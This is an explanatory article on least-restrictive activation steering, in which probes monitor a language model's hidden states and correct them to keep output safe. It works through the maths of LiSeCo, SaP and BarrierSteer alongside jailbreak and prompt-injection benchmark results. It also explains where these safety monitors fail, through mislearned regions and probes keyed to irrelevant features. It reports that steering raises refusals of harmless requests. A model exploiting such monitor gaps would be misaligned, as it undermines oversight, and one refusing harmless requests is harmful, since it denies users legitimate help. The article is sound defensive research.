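# Least-restrictive activation steering: the smallest change to a language model's hidden states that keeps its output safe

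## Hidden states, steering and the idea of a safety filter

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a large language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. The weights, which are set during training, stay unchanged. Developers use steering to push a model toward honesty or away from toxic language, for example, and they can switch it on or off for each request.

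Least-restrictive steering is a cautious branch of this family. A monitor checks the model's hidden states as it generates text and leaves them alone while they look harmless. Otherwise, a second component changes them to steer the text away from harm. For most methods of this kind, researchers also claim that the change is small. They took the idea from control theory, which uses similar devices to keep cars on the road and aircraft from hitting the ground, and inherited an ambiguity in the word "minimal" with it.

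### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

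The hidden state, or activation, at layer ℓ is the vector that the layer outputs for one token position. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, indexes activations by layer, component within the layer and token position. A 200-token answer from a 32-layer model therefore involves about 6,400 hidden states at the layer outputs alone, and a steering method has to specify which of them it changes.

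Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barrier Steering* that the hidden state at a given point in an answer holds information about the user's query and everything the model has written so far, not just the current token. A small classifier, called a probe, can therefore estimate from this one vector whether the answer is harmful, without a second language model having to read the text.

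### Adding a direction and removing one

The simplest way to steer is to find a direction in the space of hidden states and push along it. One collects hidden states from safe texts and from unsafe texts, averages each group, and subtracts:

r = (mean of safe states) − (mean of unsafe states)

While the model runs, the software then replaces each hidden state h with

h' = h + αr

where α sets the strength. The vector r is a steering vector, and the method goes by the name of activation addition. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) describes a version of it, contrastive activation addition, as the standard recipe.

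Directional ablation takes something away instead:

h' = h − r(rᵀh)/(rᵀr)

Here rᵀh is the dot product of r and h, and the subtracted term is the part of h along r. For example, let h = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0). Addition with α = 1 gives (5, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4), and it would give the same result if r were ten times as long.

Addition moves every hidden state by the same distance, |α|‖r‖. Ablation moves a state h by |rᵀh|/‖r‖, which depends on the size of its component along r. No shorter move can bring that component to zero, so ablation is already a minimal change in one exact sense, but this minimality turns out to give little protection.

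### Why a fixed push damages harmless text

Tran and colleagues tested both operations on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Directional ablation cut the success rate of an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, from 70% to 32%. But it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 74.22% to 49.51%, and raised refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark from 28.0% to 43.2%. The operation was applied to the mathematics problems in the same way as to the attacks, although the problems needed no safety correction.

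Addition did less damage to the same model, leaving GSM8K accuracy at 73.69%, but it barely reduced the average success rate of nine other attacks, from 19.50% to 19.00%. On Ministral-8B, ablation neither lowered accuracy much nor made attacks less successful. The risk of damage therefore varies with the model and the strength of the push, and a fixed push applies the same strength whether or not it is needed.

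Several mechanisms probably contribute. A steering vector is an average over examples, and its effect can differ considerably between inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites work by Tan and colleagues in which the vector shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), steered states also drift in length or direction away from those the model normally produces as the steering gets stronger or is repeated across tokens. The text then becomes less fluent and more repetitive.

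Steering meant to change one behaviour also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity in direction between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the observed coupling between behaviours, so it is a weak predictor of these side effects.

Wehner and colleagues are more optimistic. Citing several studies, they count low impact on capabilities among the field's advantages, though they also list preserving performance as an open challenge. Their view is easier to reconcile with the less optimistic one given that steering for style can be weak, while steering meant to withstand an attacker usually has to be stronger. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides some direct evidence that taking account of the current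 state helps. It compared uniform steering with "projection-aware" methods, which adjust to a state's position along the steering direction. On two models given malicious system prompts, the projection-aware methods restored the desired traits about as well as uniform steering, preserved capabilities better, and avoided the build-up of repetition over long conversations.

### Safety filters

Control engineers have worked on a different form of this problem for decades. A controller built for performance, or a human driver, nearly always does the right thing, and engineers want to prevent the rare catastrophe without degrading performance the rest of the time. They use a safety filter, which *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and modifies the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. Every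 such filter has a monitoring part and an intervention part.

One of these filters saved a student pilot in May 2016, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The student lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In ordinary flight, the same system passes the pilot's commands through unchanged.

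A car driving toward a wall shows the logic more simply. Braking at a deceleration of a from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), so at 30 metres per second with brakes that manage 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 56 metres. A driver-assistance system can leave the driver entirely free until the gap shrinks to that figure, and then brake. Waiting until the bumper touches the wall would be no use. Hobbs and colleagues make the point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour: it has not crashed, but it is not safe, because no available action can stop it in time. The safe set contains only the states from which the system can still avoid failure. (For text, this calls for a forecast of where a half-written answer is heading, which some steering methods attempt.)

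The idea of a safety filter also applies to systems other than vehicles and aircraft. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical filter for conversations that changes an assistant's advice so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

### Acting rarely and acting gently

Hsu and colleagues call a filter least-restrictive if it overrides only actions that would take the system immediately out of the largest possible safe set. This definition specifies when the filter acts, but not how strongly. In the standard construction, the filter hands control to a fallback policy that steers as far from danger as it can, regardless of the action it overrides.

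Gentleness is a separate requirement. Filters based on control barrier functions (functions that are non-negative on the safe set and limit how a state may move) solve a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ½‖u − u_task‖², subject to u meeting the safety condition

where u_task is the action the driver or controller intended. The filter returns the closest permissible action, so this is a minimal-change rule.

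Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) separate the two properties most cleanly, in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They describe any filter as a set of allowed safe actions and a distance for choosing among them. Their least-restrictive filter does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, where it allows only the fallback policy's action. Their "smooth" least-restrictive filter also waits until then, but it allows every safe action and picks the one nearest to the action originally intended. In a simulated blimp flight among obstacles, the first filter made the controls jump to their limits, while the smooth filter avoided this where possible.

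The two filters would do the same thing in a car that is heading straight for a wall and can only brake, since full braking is the one safe action left. They would act differently if the car could also steer and the road had a bend, because a slight turn might be enough, while the fallback policy would turn and brake hard.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) compared two safety filters with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove with a last-resort filter that took over completely at the edge of the safe set, another with a filter that chose the closest safe action, and a third with no help. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger. The last-resort filter acted less often, during 19.7% of driving time compared with 30.3% for the closest-action filter. But it changed the driver's inputs more, by an average of 0.305 compared with 0.184 (steering, throttle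 and brake each ran on a scale from −1 to 1).

If those averages are per intervention, the total correction over a session was nearly the same, about 0.060 compared with 0.056 per unit of driving time. The drivers still noticed how it was distributed, and those with the closest-action filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control. Accidents did not differ significantly between the two filters.

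The gentler filter acted more often because its safety condition was stricter. It limited how fast the car's safety margin could shrink, so it began making small corrections well before the margin ran out. Intervening rarely and intervening gently can therefore conflict, though a designer can achieve a good measure of both. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let a robot's intended action run whenever a learned critic scores it as safe. Otherwise, they sample alternatives and use the passing one closest to the intended action. They report that this worked better overall than executing the first action drawn from the safety policy.

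The terms for these filters are easy to confuse. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses "least restrictive" only for filters that intervene just near the boundary, and "minimally invasive" for another formulation. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "minimally restrictive" for waiting to intervene and "minimally modifies" for choosing the nearest safe action.

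### From roads to text

A safety filter acts on a system that changes over time, such as a moving car. To apply one to a language model, researchers usually treat generation as a path through the space of hidden states, in which each new token moves the model from one point to the next. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, write this as z_{t+1} = f(z_t + u_t), where z_t is the hidden state at one chosen layer and u_t is the correction.

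This description simplifies real language models in two ways. A transformer keeps a growing cache of intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so two conversations could pass through the same z_t and still continue differently. Also, f gives a single next state only if the model always picks its most probable token, but deployed models commonly sample at random. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge both simplifications. Any guarantee about the path holds for the simplified system and applies to the real one only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

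Their correction also shows how the two meanings of "minimal" get mixed. It is zero while V(z_t), a learned forecast of the worst safety score still to come, stays above a threshold. Below the threshold, the method searches a ball of radius R around the current state for the correction that makes V as large as possible. Karnik and Bansal call the filter least-restrictive, which is fair, and say that it "minimally perturbs" the hidden states, which the formula does not support. If a nudge a tenth as long as R were enough for safety, the rule could still choose one of full length. The radius caps the correction without minimising it. (Bansal is also a co-author of the Borquez paper, where the distinction is sharp.)

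### The general problem

One can state what most of these methods are after in two lines. Given a hidden state h, find a correction u that solves

minimise cost(u), subject to h + u meeting a safety condition

with u = 0 if h already meets it.

If the objective is zero for no change and positive for any other, the second line follows from the first, because the smallest change to a state that already meets the safety condition is no change. A minimal-change method is therefore least-restrictive with respect to its own safety condition. A least-restrictive method need not make the smallest change, as the last-resort filter shows. How often a minimal-change method intervenes depends on the condition. Directional ablation solves the problem exactly when the objective is the Euclidean length of the change and the condition is "no component along r". Hardly any hidden state already meets that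 condition, so the method changes almost all of them, on mathematics problems as much as on attacks. This is how a provably smallest change could lower a mathematics score by about 25 percentage points.

Every method has to settle four things:

- The region: which hidden states count as unsafe. Designers normally learn this from labelled examples, and its boundary may be flat or curved.
- The trigger: the test that decides whether to correct at all. It may be the region's own boundary, a boundary with a margin, or a forecast.
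- The cost: how to measure the size of a correction. Euclidean length is the common default, but length and effect can diverge. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* removed a small part of each steering vector, roughly preserving its length and direction, and cut the curvature of the model's behavioural response along it by a median factor of four.
- The place: which layers and which tokens to change. Both Tran and colleagues and Karnik and Bansal work at layer 20. Acting at several layers at once is riskier to reason about, since a change low in the stack alters what arrives higher up, a cascading effect that *Representation Engineering* (2023) flagged early on.

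When to correct a hidden state and how to correct it are separate choices, and a good trigger does not make up for a crude correction. Tran and colleagues tried using their learned safety boundary only to detect states that looked unsafe, then applied a fixed addition or ablation to those states. This reduced attack success much less than their full method, which also computes the direction and size of each correction from the current state.

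## Learning where the unsafe region lies

An engineer can often write a formula for a car's unsafe region, because the position of the wall and the strength of the brakes are known. Nobody can do this for hidden states, so designers learn the region from examples. Mistakes in the learned region carry over into every later step. If the region leaves out a dangerous state, the filter won't correct that state, however well it corrects others.

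The procedure is similar across methods. Designers collect texts and label each one safe or unsafe. They run the language model over every text once (a forward pass) and save the hidden states at one or more layers. Then they train a small classifier to distinguish the two groups of states. The classifier scores every point in the space, and the points where the score equals a chosen threshold form the decision boundary, which becomes the edge of the unsafe region. On two high-end graphics chips, Tran and colleagues needed only 15 minutes to an hour per model to collect the states, and at most ten minutes to train the classifiers.

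### One flat boundary

The simplest region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, learn one at every layer for their method, LiSeCo. Each layer has a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the hidden state x for "non-toxic" and another for "toxic" and converts the two into probabilities. If w is the difference between the two sets of weights, then

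P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + exp(wᵀx))

The unsafe region contains every x for which this probability is at least p, which rearranges to

wᵀx ≤ log(1/p − 1)

Changing p shifts the boundary along w without tilting it. The right-hand side is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.01, so a lower p enlarges the unsafe region and makes the filter more conservative.

Cheng and colleagues used 30,000 online comments, half of them labelled toxic by human annotators, and trained the probes on 80% of them and tested on the rest. For each comment they used only the hidden state at the last token, because only that position draws on the whole text. Averaged over layers and five random seeds, accuracy was 86.0% for Mistral-7B, 87.2% for Llama-3-8B and 89.6% for Pythia-6.9B, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15.

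### Several flat facets

A single flat boundary cannot separate safe states from harmful ones if the harmful ones lie on opposite sides, for example with insults on one side and instructions for fraud on the other. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) therefore enclose the safe states in a polytope, a region with several flat sides, or facets. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), treats a state as safe if it lies on the inner side of every facet and unsafe otherwise.

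Each facet k gives a state a score s_k, which is negative inside the facet and positive outside. Leaving aside some terms that keep the weights and features small, the training loss is

- for a safe state: the sum over all facets of max(0, κ + s_k)
- for an unsafe state: max(0, κ − s_z), for one assigned facet z

This is a hinge loss, which is zero once a state is on the correct side by a margin of κ. With two facets and κ = 1, a safe state with scores −3 and −0.5 is inside both facets but within the margin of the second, so it adds 0.5 to the loss. An unsafe state with scores 2 and −4 is assigned to the first facet, which it violates by more than the margin, so it adds nothing. Its score on the second facet does not affect the loss.

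The algorithm first assigns each unsafe example to the facet its hidden state violates most. A few facets could then handle nearly all the unsafe examples, so the algorithm randomly moves some examples to other facets they violate until they are spread more evenly. This only partly works, and Chen and colleagues found that many facets stayed inactive. Others specialised in particular kinds of harm, even though the training labels did not distinguish between them. For example, one facet responded mainly to mentions of kidnapping and another to bullying.

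SaP computes its scores from 16,384 features, which a "concept encoder" produces by applying a linear layer to the hidden state and setting negative values to zero. The facets are flat in the space of these features, but in the original space of hidden states they bend wherever a feature switches on or off. Tran and colleagues describe SaP as limited to linear boundaries, which is true only in the feature space. The bends can greatly affect how well SaP blocks attacks. Chen and colleagues tested SaP with and without the encoder on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and of attacks that try to get a model to answer them. Without the encoder, the average attack success rate rose from 1.7% to 51.5% on Ministral-8B and from 0.1% to 5.9% on Llama2-7B. On Qwen2-1.5B it changed little, from 0.8% to 0.4%.

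### A curved boundary

Tran and colleagues drop flatness altogether in their method, BarrierSteer. They train several barrier functions b_k, four by default, each of them a five-layer neural network that turns a hidden state h into one number. The state counts as safe if all the numbers are non-negative. The losses are

- for a safe state: the sum over all barriers of max(0, −b_k(h))
- for an unsafe state: max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε)

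A safe state therefore has to satisfy every barrier, while an unsafe state has to violate at least one by a margin of ε. Taking the minimum selects the barrier with the lowest value, which replaces SaP's procedure for assigning facets. Because only unsafe states need a margin, a safe state right on the boundary adds nothing to the training loss, although a slight disturbance could push it into the unsafe region.

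The extra flexibility takes many more parameters. On Qwen2-1.5B, one neural barrier has 5.9 million, while a linear probe on the same hidden states would have 1,537. Both loss terms depend only on the value of b_k, but the correction also uses its slope, so neither term rewards a slope that is useful for steering.

### One label for every token

A steering method needs a safety label for each token's hidden state, but annotators and automated judges normally label whole answers. Tran and colleagues copy each answer's label to all of its tokens. If an answer contains instructions for fraud, its polite opening, its commas and any closing warning are all labeled unsafe too.

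Their defence is that hidden states carry context. This is a good argument for labelling a harmless word as unsafe in the middle of a harmful passage, but a weaker one for labelling the first few words of an answer. When a model picks tokens at random, two answers to the same prompt can start identically before one refuses and the other complies. The hidden states of the shared opening are the same in both but get opposite labels, so a classifier can at best learn the probability that such an opening leads to harm. Tran and colleagues always let the model pick its most probable token, which rules out exact clashes of this kind, though near-identical prompts can still produce similar ones. Early in an answer, the label therefore acts as a forecast, and Karnik and Bansal make forecasting the explicit goal of their value function.

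Copying labels also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. Tran and colleagues obtained about 2.75 million labelled states per model from 320 harmful behaviours and nine attack methods, but states from the same answer resemble one another and share any labelling error. The share of unsafe states also varies widely between models. It is 54% for Ministral-8B but only 3.6% for Llama-2-7B, which resisted most of the attacks. A classifier that called every Llama-2-7B state safe would be 96.4% accurate on that data but would miss every unsafe state.

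Chen and colleagues classify whole sentences from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 categories of harm, using the hidden state at the last word. In their HarmBench steering experiments, they copy the answer's label to every token, as Tran and colleagues do. LiSeCo's probes are trained only on last tokens. This avoids mislabelled openings but creates a mismatch, because the probes are trained on complete comments written by people and then applied to half-finished text written by a model. Copied labels, though less reliable for openings, come from the setting in which the filter will operate.

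Tran and colleagues use the same automated HarmBench classifier to label their training answers and to judge the steered answers. If the classifier consistently misses some kind of harm, the learned unsafe region will probably leave it out too, and the reported success rates will not reflect the error.

### The more accurate classifier steered worse

Chen and colleagues compared SaP with an ordinary neural network of about the same size, trained as a safe/unsafe classifier with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. They then used both in the same steering procedure. The table below shows accuracy on held-out test data and attack success averaged over nine attacks.

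| Model | Accuracy: SaP | Accuracy: network | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: SaP | Attack success: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 12.9% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 55.8% | 3.0% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 27.6% | 11.8% | 16.4% |

The network classified better than SaP on all three models but defended worse. On Ministral-8B, one attack, AutoPrompt, even succeeded more often with the network's steering than with no defence (74.3% against 48.3%). Five more layers did not close the gap. The network defended slightly better in only one case, stopping an adaptive attack completely on Llama2-7B, while SaP let 2% through.

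Chen and colleagues conclude that good steering needs a good geometric model of the space. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the network differed from SaP in training loss as well as shape, and correction settings that suit one may not suit the other. SaP also produced incoherent text under many attacks on Ministral-8B, which may account for part of the low attack success rate there. Neural boundaries can also steer well. In Tran and colleagues' tests on Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer, which uses neural boundaries, reduced average attack success to 0.8%, compared with 23.9% for SaP.

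That 23.9% is far above the 1.7% that Chen and colleagues report for SaP on a similar set of attacks and the same model. One likely reason is how each team held out its test data. Chen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the attack prompts, so the same harmful behaviour could appear in both training and test prompts. Tran and colleagues tested on 80 behaviours that were absent from training. A learned region can do well on Chen and colleagues' easier test and still have large gaps.

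In the LiSeCo paper, Cheng and colleagues compared the probes' scores for generated text with those of a separate toxicity classifier. The rank correlation was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia, the last not statistically significant. The probes' accuracy on comments ranked the models in the opposite order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the comparison included steered text, whose probe scores LiSeCo had pushed down. Still, the Pythia result shows that a probe can classify nine in ten comments correctly even when its scores are almost unrelated to the toxicity of the text the model generates.

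### Why a good classifier can give a bad direction

A classifier only has to put hidden states on the correct side of a boundary. For steering, moving a state across the boundary must also change what the model writes next, and many boundaries that classify equally well differ in this respect.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first determines whether the model goes on to write something harmful. The second records a feature of the prompt that has no effect on the answer, such as the odd punctuation common in automated attacks. Safe examples cluster around (1, 1) and unsafe ones around (−1, −1). Probes with weights (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both separate the clusters perfectly. Steering then moves an unsafe state at (−1, −1) by the shortest route to the probe's boundary, where the weighted sum of the coordinates is zero. The first probe moves the state to about (0.09, −0.89), which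 removes the harmful tendency. The second moves it to about (−0.89, 0.09), which reaches the boundary by removing the punctuation feature and leaves the model still about to write something harmful.

More accuracy would not fix this, and could make it worse if the irrelevant feature happened to be the more reliable clue in the training data. Other problems probably add to it:

- A network trained with cross-entropy can become so confident that its output probability barely responds to small changes in the state. If the correction follows the slope of that probability, there is little to follow.
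- A correction can move a state to a place where the training set had no examples. The classifier still gives a score there, but nothing in the data supports it.
- The rest of the model acts after the correction. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a state can look safe at layer 20 while later layers and the choice of tokens still produce unsafe text.

A direction can steer a model well even if it is a relatively weak detector of harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons from open-weight models for both detection and steering. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. A designer who selected directions by detection accuracy alone would have rejected many of them.

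### Does the boundary need to curve?

Tran and colleagues compared flat and curved boundaries more cleanly than the comparison between SaP and the ordinary network did. Using Qwen2-1.5B and WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful prompts in 14 risk categories, they trained one neural barrier per category, then replaced each barrier with a linear probe trained on the same data. Together, the 14 probes form a polytope whose facets, unlike SaP's, are flat in the hidden-state space itself.

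Without steering, 22.8% of the model's answers to 1,120 held-out prompts were harmful. With the default rule for merging the barriers, this fell to 0.86% for neural barriers and 2.89% for linear ones. Neural barriers also did better under the two other merging rules, with 1.82% of answers harmful compared with 8.87% under one rule, and 10.60% compared with 12.44% under the other. Curvature helped under all three rules, but the choice of rule mattered at least as much, since linear barriers under the default rule led to fewer harmful answers than neural barriers under the worst rule.

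The linear version still achieved about nine-tenths of the reduction. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference reflects a more accurate region, because this comparison measured only harmful answers. A region that is too large would also reduce harmful answers, while interfering with harmless text. That may have happened here, because the comparison used a steering strength of 1. In separate tests at that strength, on the same model with barriers trained on HarmBench, refusals of harmless requests rose from 27.6% to 76.9%.

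The barriers do not seem very specific to the categories they were trained on. When used alone, a neural barrier trained on one category cut the harmful rate across all 14 categories to 4.7% on average. The overall rate was lower with the defamation barrier (3.0%) than with the toxic language barrier (6.6%). Perhaps the barriers mostly detect something that harmful answers have in common, such as the model's willingness to comply.

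### When one direction has several effects

Linear methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept such as "toxic" or "formal" as a direction in the space of hidden states. The hypothesis assumes that moving further along a direction gives more of that concept, and that adding two directions gives both concepts.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths. At one strength, for instance, it makes the model write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

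One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, searching specifically for this effect, and a direction obtained by averaging real hidden states might behave better. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it. These are fair points, but the experiments prove only that a model can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways. They don't establish how often this happens with ordinary probe directions, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

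The result about strength is more worrying for least-restrictive steering, because states deeper inside the unsafe region need a larger push. If a larger push in the same direction can have a different kind of effect, the filter could work on borderline text but have unintended effects on the most dangerous text.

Other work suggests similar problems with directions that were not designed to cause failures. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) tries to explain why the effect of steering vectors varies across inputs. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into many candidate features. The vectors contained the features for their own concepts no more often than chance. This may partly reflect flaws in the autoencoder's features,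 so it is weaker evidence than a failure to steer would be.

The advantages of linear methods are mainly practical. Linear probes detected toxicity in comments with nearly 90% accuracy, and linear barriers removed most of the harmful answers in Tran and colleagues' comparison. Linear models have few parameters to overfit, and the smallest change that moves a hidden state across a flat boundary has an exact formula. The direction of that change is also the same everywhere, whereas the slope of a neural barrier can be erratic where training data is sparse.

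*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors work better for behaviours where the states with and without the behaviour are well separated, and where the differences between them point in similar directions across examples. A designer can measure both properties on the training data before steering, and has good reason to try a curved boundary if either is poor.

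## The smallest push across a flat boundary

When a flat boundary separates safe from unsafe hidden states, the smallest correction moves an unsafe state to the boundary along the perpendicular, which is the shortest path from a point to a plane. Linear Semantic Control (LiSeCo), from 2024, makes this correction for each new token at each layer it controls. Activation capping, a 2026 method for keeping chatbots in character, makes the same kind of correction with a different boundary.

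### Deriving the push

LiSeCo's probe gives a hidden state x the toxicity probability 1/(1 + exp(wᵀx)), and the operator chooses the highest probability p to tolerate. The correction θ solves

minimise ‖θ‖², subject to 1/(1 + exp(wᵀ(x + θ))) ≤ p

This is the same linear condition as before, now applied to the corrected state:

wᵀ(x + θ) ≥ b, where b = log(1/p − 1)

One can split any candidate θ into a part along w and a part v at right angles to it, so that θ = cw + v. The second part does nothing for the condition, because wᵀv = 0, but it adds ‖v‖² to the cost. The best correction therefore has v = 0, and only c remains to be chosen. If x already meets the condition, c = 0. Otherwise the smallest sufficient c is the one that makes wᵀx + c‖w‖² equal to b, which gives

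θ = [(log(1/p − 1) − wᵀx) / ‖w‖²] w

Moving along the boundary leaves wᵀx unchanged, so w is at right angles to the boundary and θ is the perpendicular from x to it. The length of θ, (b − wᵀx)/‖w‖, is the distance from x to the boundary.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, derive the same formula from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for constrained optima. Their paper, revised in 2026, reworks the original by Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso. It also allows a lower limit on the score, so the method can add a property as well as remove one.

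### A worked example

Let w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and x = (−1, 0.5). Then wᵀx = −1 and the toxicity probability is about 0.73. For p = 0.1, b is about 2.20, so wᵀx has to rise by 3.20:

θ = (3.20/25)(3, 4) ≈ (0.38, 0.51)

This push is about 0.64 long and moves the state to about (−0.62, 1.01), where the toxicity probability is exactly 0.1. A limit ten times as strict, p = 0.01, needs a push about 1.12 long, which is less than twice the length.

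A fixed steering vector applies the same push whatever x is. The table compares LiSeCo at p = 0.1 with a fixed push of length 0.64 along w, which is exactly what the middle state needs.

| State x | Toxicity before | Length of LiSeCo's push | Toxicity after LiSeCo | Toxicity after the fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
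| (−2, 0) | 0.998 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The fixed push moves the first state needlessly and leaves the third almost as toxic as before. It is still the best solution to the reverse problem, which Cheng and Amo Alonso also solve. In that problem, the correction has a maximum length and the aim is to make toxicity as low as possible. The solution always uses the full permitted length along w. An operator who worries most about damaging the text might prefer this version, because LiSeCo doesn't limit the length of the push. A state far inside the unsafe region gets a very long push, possibly to a place where the probe had no training examples.

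The length of the push also depends on how steeply the probe's probability changes near the boundary. It equals the distance to the boundary for p = 0.5, plus log(1/p − 1)/‖w‖. Doubling w to (6, 8) keeps the 50% boundary in place but doubles the steepness around it, which shrinks the push for p = 0.1 from 0.64 to 0.42. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses essentially the same formula to keep a model's statements grounded in an image, and describes the size of the push as "geometric and not heuristic". That is correct for a given probe and threshold, but the length of w depends on choices such as how long the probe trains and how strongly the training penalises large weights, so two teams that both set p = 0.1 can get quite different pushes.

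*ARGUS* (2025) applies the formula to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Its probe distinguishes states in which the model follows the user from those in which it follows the injected text. The correction moves a state past the boundary to a fixed safety margin, and is zero for states already beyond that margin. Choosing p below 0.5 has the same effect in LiSeCo.

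### One layer at a time

The problem that Cheng and Amo Alonso first write down is harder than the one they solve. It asks for the corrections at all controlled layers together:

minimise the sum of ‖θ_t‖² over the layers t, subject to every corrected state meeting its layer's condition

with the added requirement that each layer computes its output from the corrected output of the layer before. An early push can then save effort later, or cause more of it.

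Solving this would mean working backward through the network for every token, which is slow. The layers are also highly non-linear, so the result might not be the true minimum. LiSeCo therefore handles each layer separately. It finds the smallest push for the current layer and applies it before the model computes the next layer.

Making the smallest possible push at each layer can make the total larger than necessary, as a toy model with one number per layer shows. Suppose the first layer outputs 0 and its state must be at least 1. The second layer doubles whatever it receives, and its state must be at least 4. The layer-by-layer method pushes by 1, which gives 2 at the second layer, and then pushes by 2. The sum of squares is 1 + 4 = 5. Pushing by 1.6 at first gives 3.2 at the second layer, which then needs a push of only 0.8. The sum of squares is then 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.2, which is the minimum.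 The layer-by-layer total is over 50% larger.

Cheng and Amo Alonso reply that the total matters little, since its only purpose is to keep the model close to its normal behaviour, while the safety condition still holds at every controlled layer. That is reasonable, but it weakens the word "minimal". The formula minimises the distance from the state that arrives at a layer, and earlier pushes have already altered that state. It doesn't limit how far the final state ends up from where it would have been without steering. (Some later methods do optimise over all layers at once.)

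In exchange, the method is fast. Each controlled layer computes one dot product and, if the trigger fires, adds one scaled vector. For Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this takes at most about 260,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. The actual delay also depends on the software, but Cheng and Amo Alonso call it negligible. Older methods such as Plug and Play, which compute gradients during generation, are much slower. Training a probe took about two minutes per layer on one graphics card, and 250 labelled comments were enough to detect toxicity with decent accuracy.

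### Did the text become less toxic?

In the original paper, Cheng and colleagues tested LiSeCo on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They took prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for measuring how readily models produce toxic text. The main test used openings that the unsteered model continued in a toxic way, and there were only 25 to 37 of these per model.

Inside the models, the correction kept the probe's score under p, as the formula implies. But the share of continuations that a separate classifier labeled toxic stayed under p only for Mistral. Mistral's probe scores also matched the classifier's most closely, though the correlation was only 0.38.

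Such small samples could not have confirmed a limit as strict as 1%. One toxic text among 37 is 2.7%, and if none of the 37 were toxic, the true rate could still be about 8%. This was early work on models from 2023 and 2024 that are small by today's standards, so it is better evidence about the method's logic than about how well it would perform now.

The revised paper has a larger test and replaces Pythia with Gemma-2-2B. Cheng and Amo Alonso cut online comments to their first ten words and kept 160 to 186 non-toxic openings per model, half of which the unsteered model had continued with toxic text. They trained the probes on scores from the same classifier that later judged the output, which removes one source of mismatch. They also set narrow target bands for the probe score, ranging from about 0.01 to about 0.99, and LiSeCo moved the states into the target band every time.

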